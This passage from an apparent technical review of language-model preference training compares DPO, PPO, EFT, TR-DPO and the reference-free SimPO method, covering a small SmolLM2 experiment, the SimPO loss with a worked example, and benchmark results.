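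The experiment with language models is weaker evidence. It used a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters as the large reference and one with 135 million as the distilled reference, with three seeds. Aligning first did better on reward and closeness to the target under both PPO and DPO. It also did better on coverage under PPO, but slightly worse under DPO. However, the reward was the log-probability of the text under a third model, distilled from the 360-million-parameter model at a low temperature. Such a model concentrates on common text, so the experiment rewarded typical output and did not test whether alignment can recover something rare. The two references also differed in size, which could explain part of the result.

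Cha and Cho also argue that DPO's updates vanish when the reference almost never gives the preferred response. The updates vanish only once the trained model has moved away from the reference. At the start, the two models are identical and every pair has a weight of one half, so DPO can raise the rare response's probability for a while before it stops too early.

Their argument implies a problem for EFT, which takes its reward from a pair of small models. If the comparisons behind that reward came from the small model's own responses, they contain no information about behaviour that the small model had lost. A larger π_base restores that behaviour, but the reward is not based on any evidence about whether people want it.

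### Training with no reference

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference from preference training. Its reward is the trained model's own log-probability for the response, divided by the response's length and multiplied by β. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out the loss, which in the notation used here is:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the rejected one has 50 with an average of −0.6. Their totals are −50 and −30, so comparing totals would favour the rejected response merely because it is shorter. At β = 2, SimPO gives them rewards of −1.0 and −1.2. The preferred response's reward is higher by 0.2, but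 this is less than a margin of γ = 0.5, so the loss keeps pushing the rewards apart.

The case for this reward is that it matches how a deployed model generates text, which is from its own probabilities. DPO instead trains the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's. *SimPO* reports better results than earlier methods across its training set-ups. Saving memory is a weaker argument because, as the paper notes, a DPO program can compute the reference model's probabilities in a separate pass.

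In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO in all four rows of the table above, but TR-DPO, which keeps a reference and updates it, beat SimPO on both Llama models. With the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval with the length correction (52.1% to 50.4%), but lost without it (46.4% to 49.2%) and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests (33.9% to 35.5%). These results don't support a general rule that removing the reference is better.

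Removing the reference from the KL penalty produced unreadable text, but SimPO succeeds without a reference in its loss, probably because it starts from a fluent model and changes it only a little. In these tests, training made one pass through about 61,000 comparisons at a low learning rate. The starting model therefore still limits how far training goes.

A developer who wants to use a SimPO-trained model in EFT still needs the model that SimPO training started from, because the length-adjusted score used in that training is not the trained model's implicit reward.
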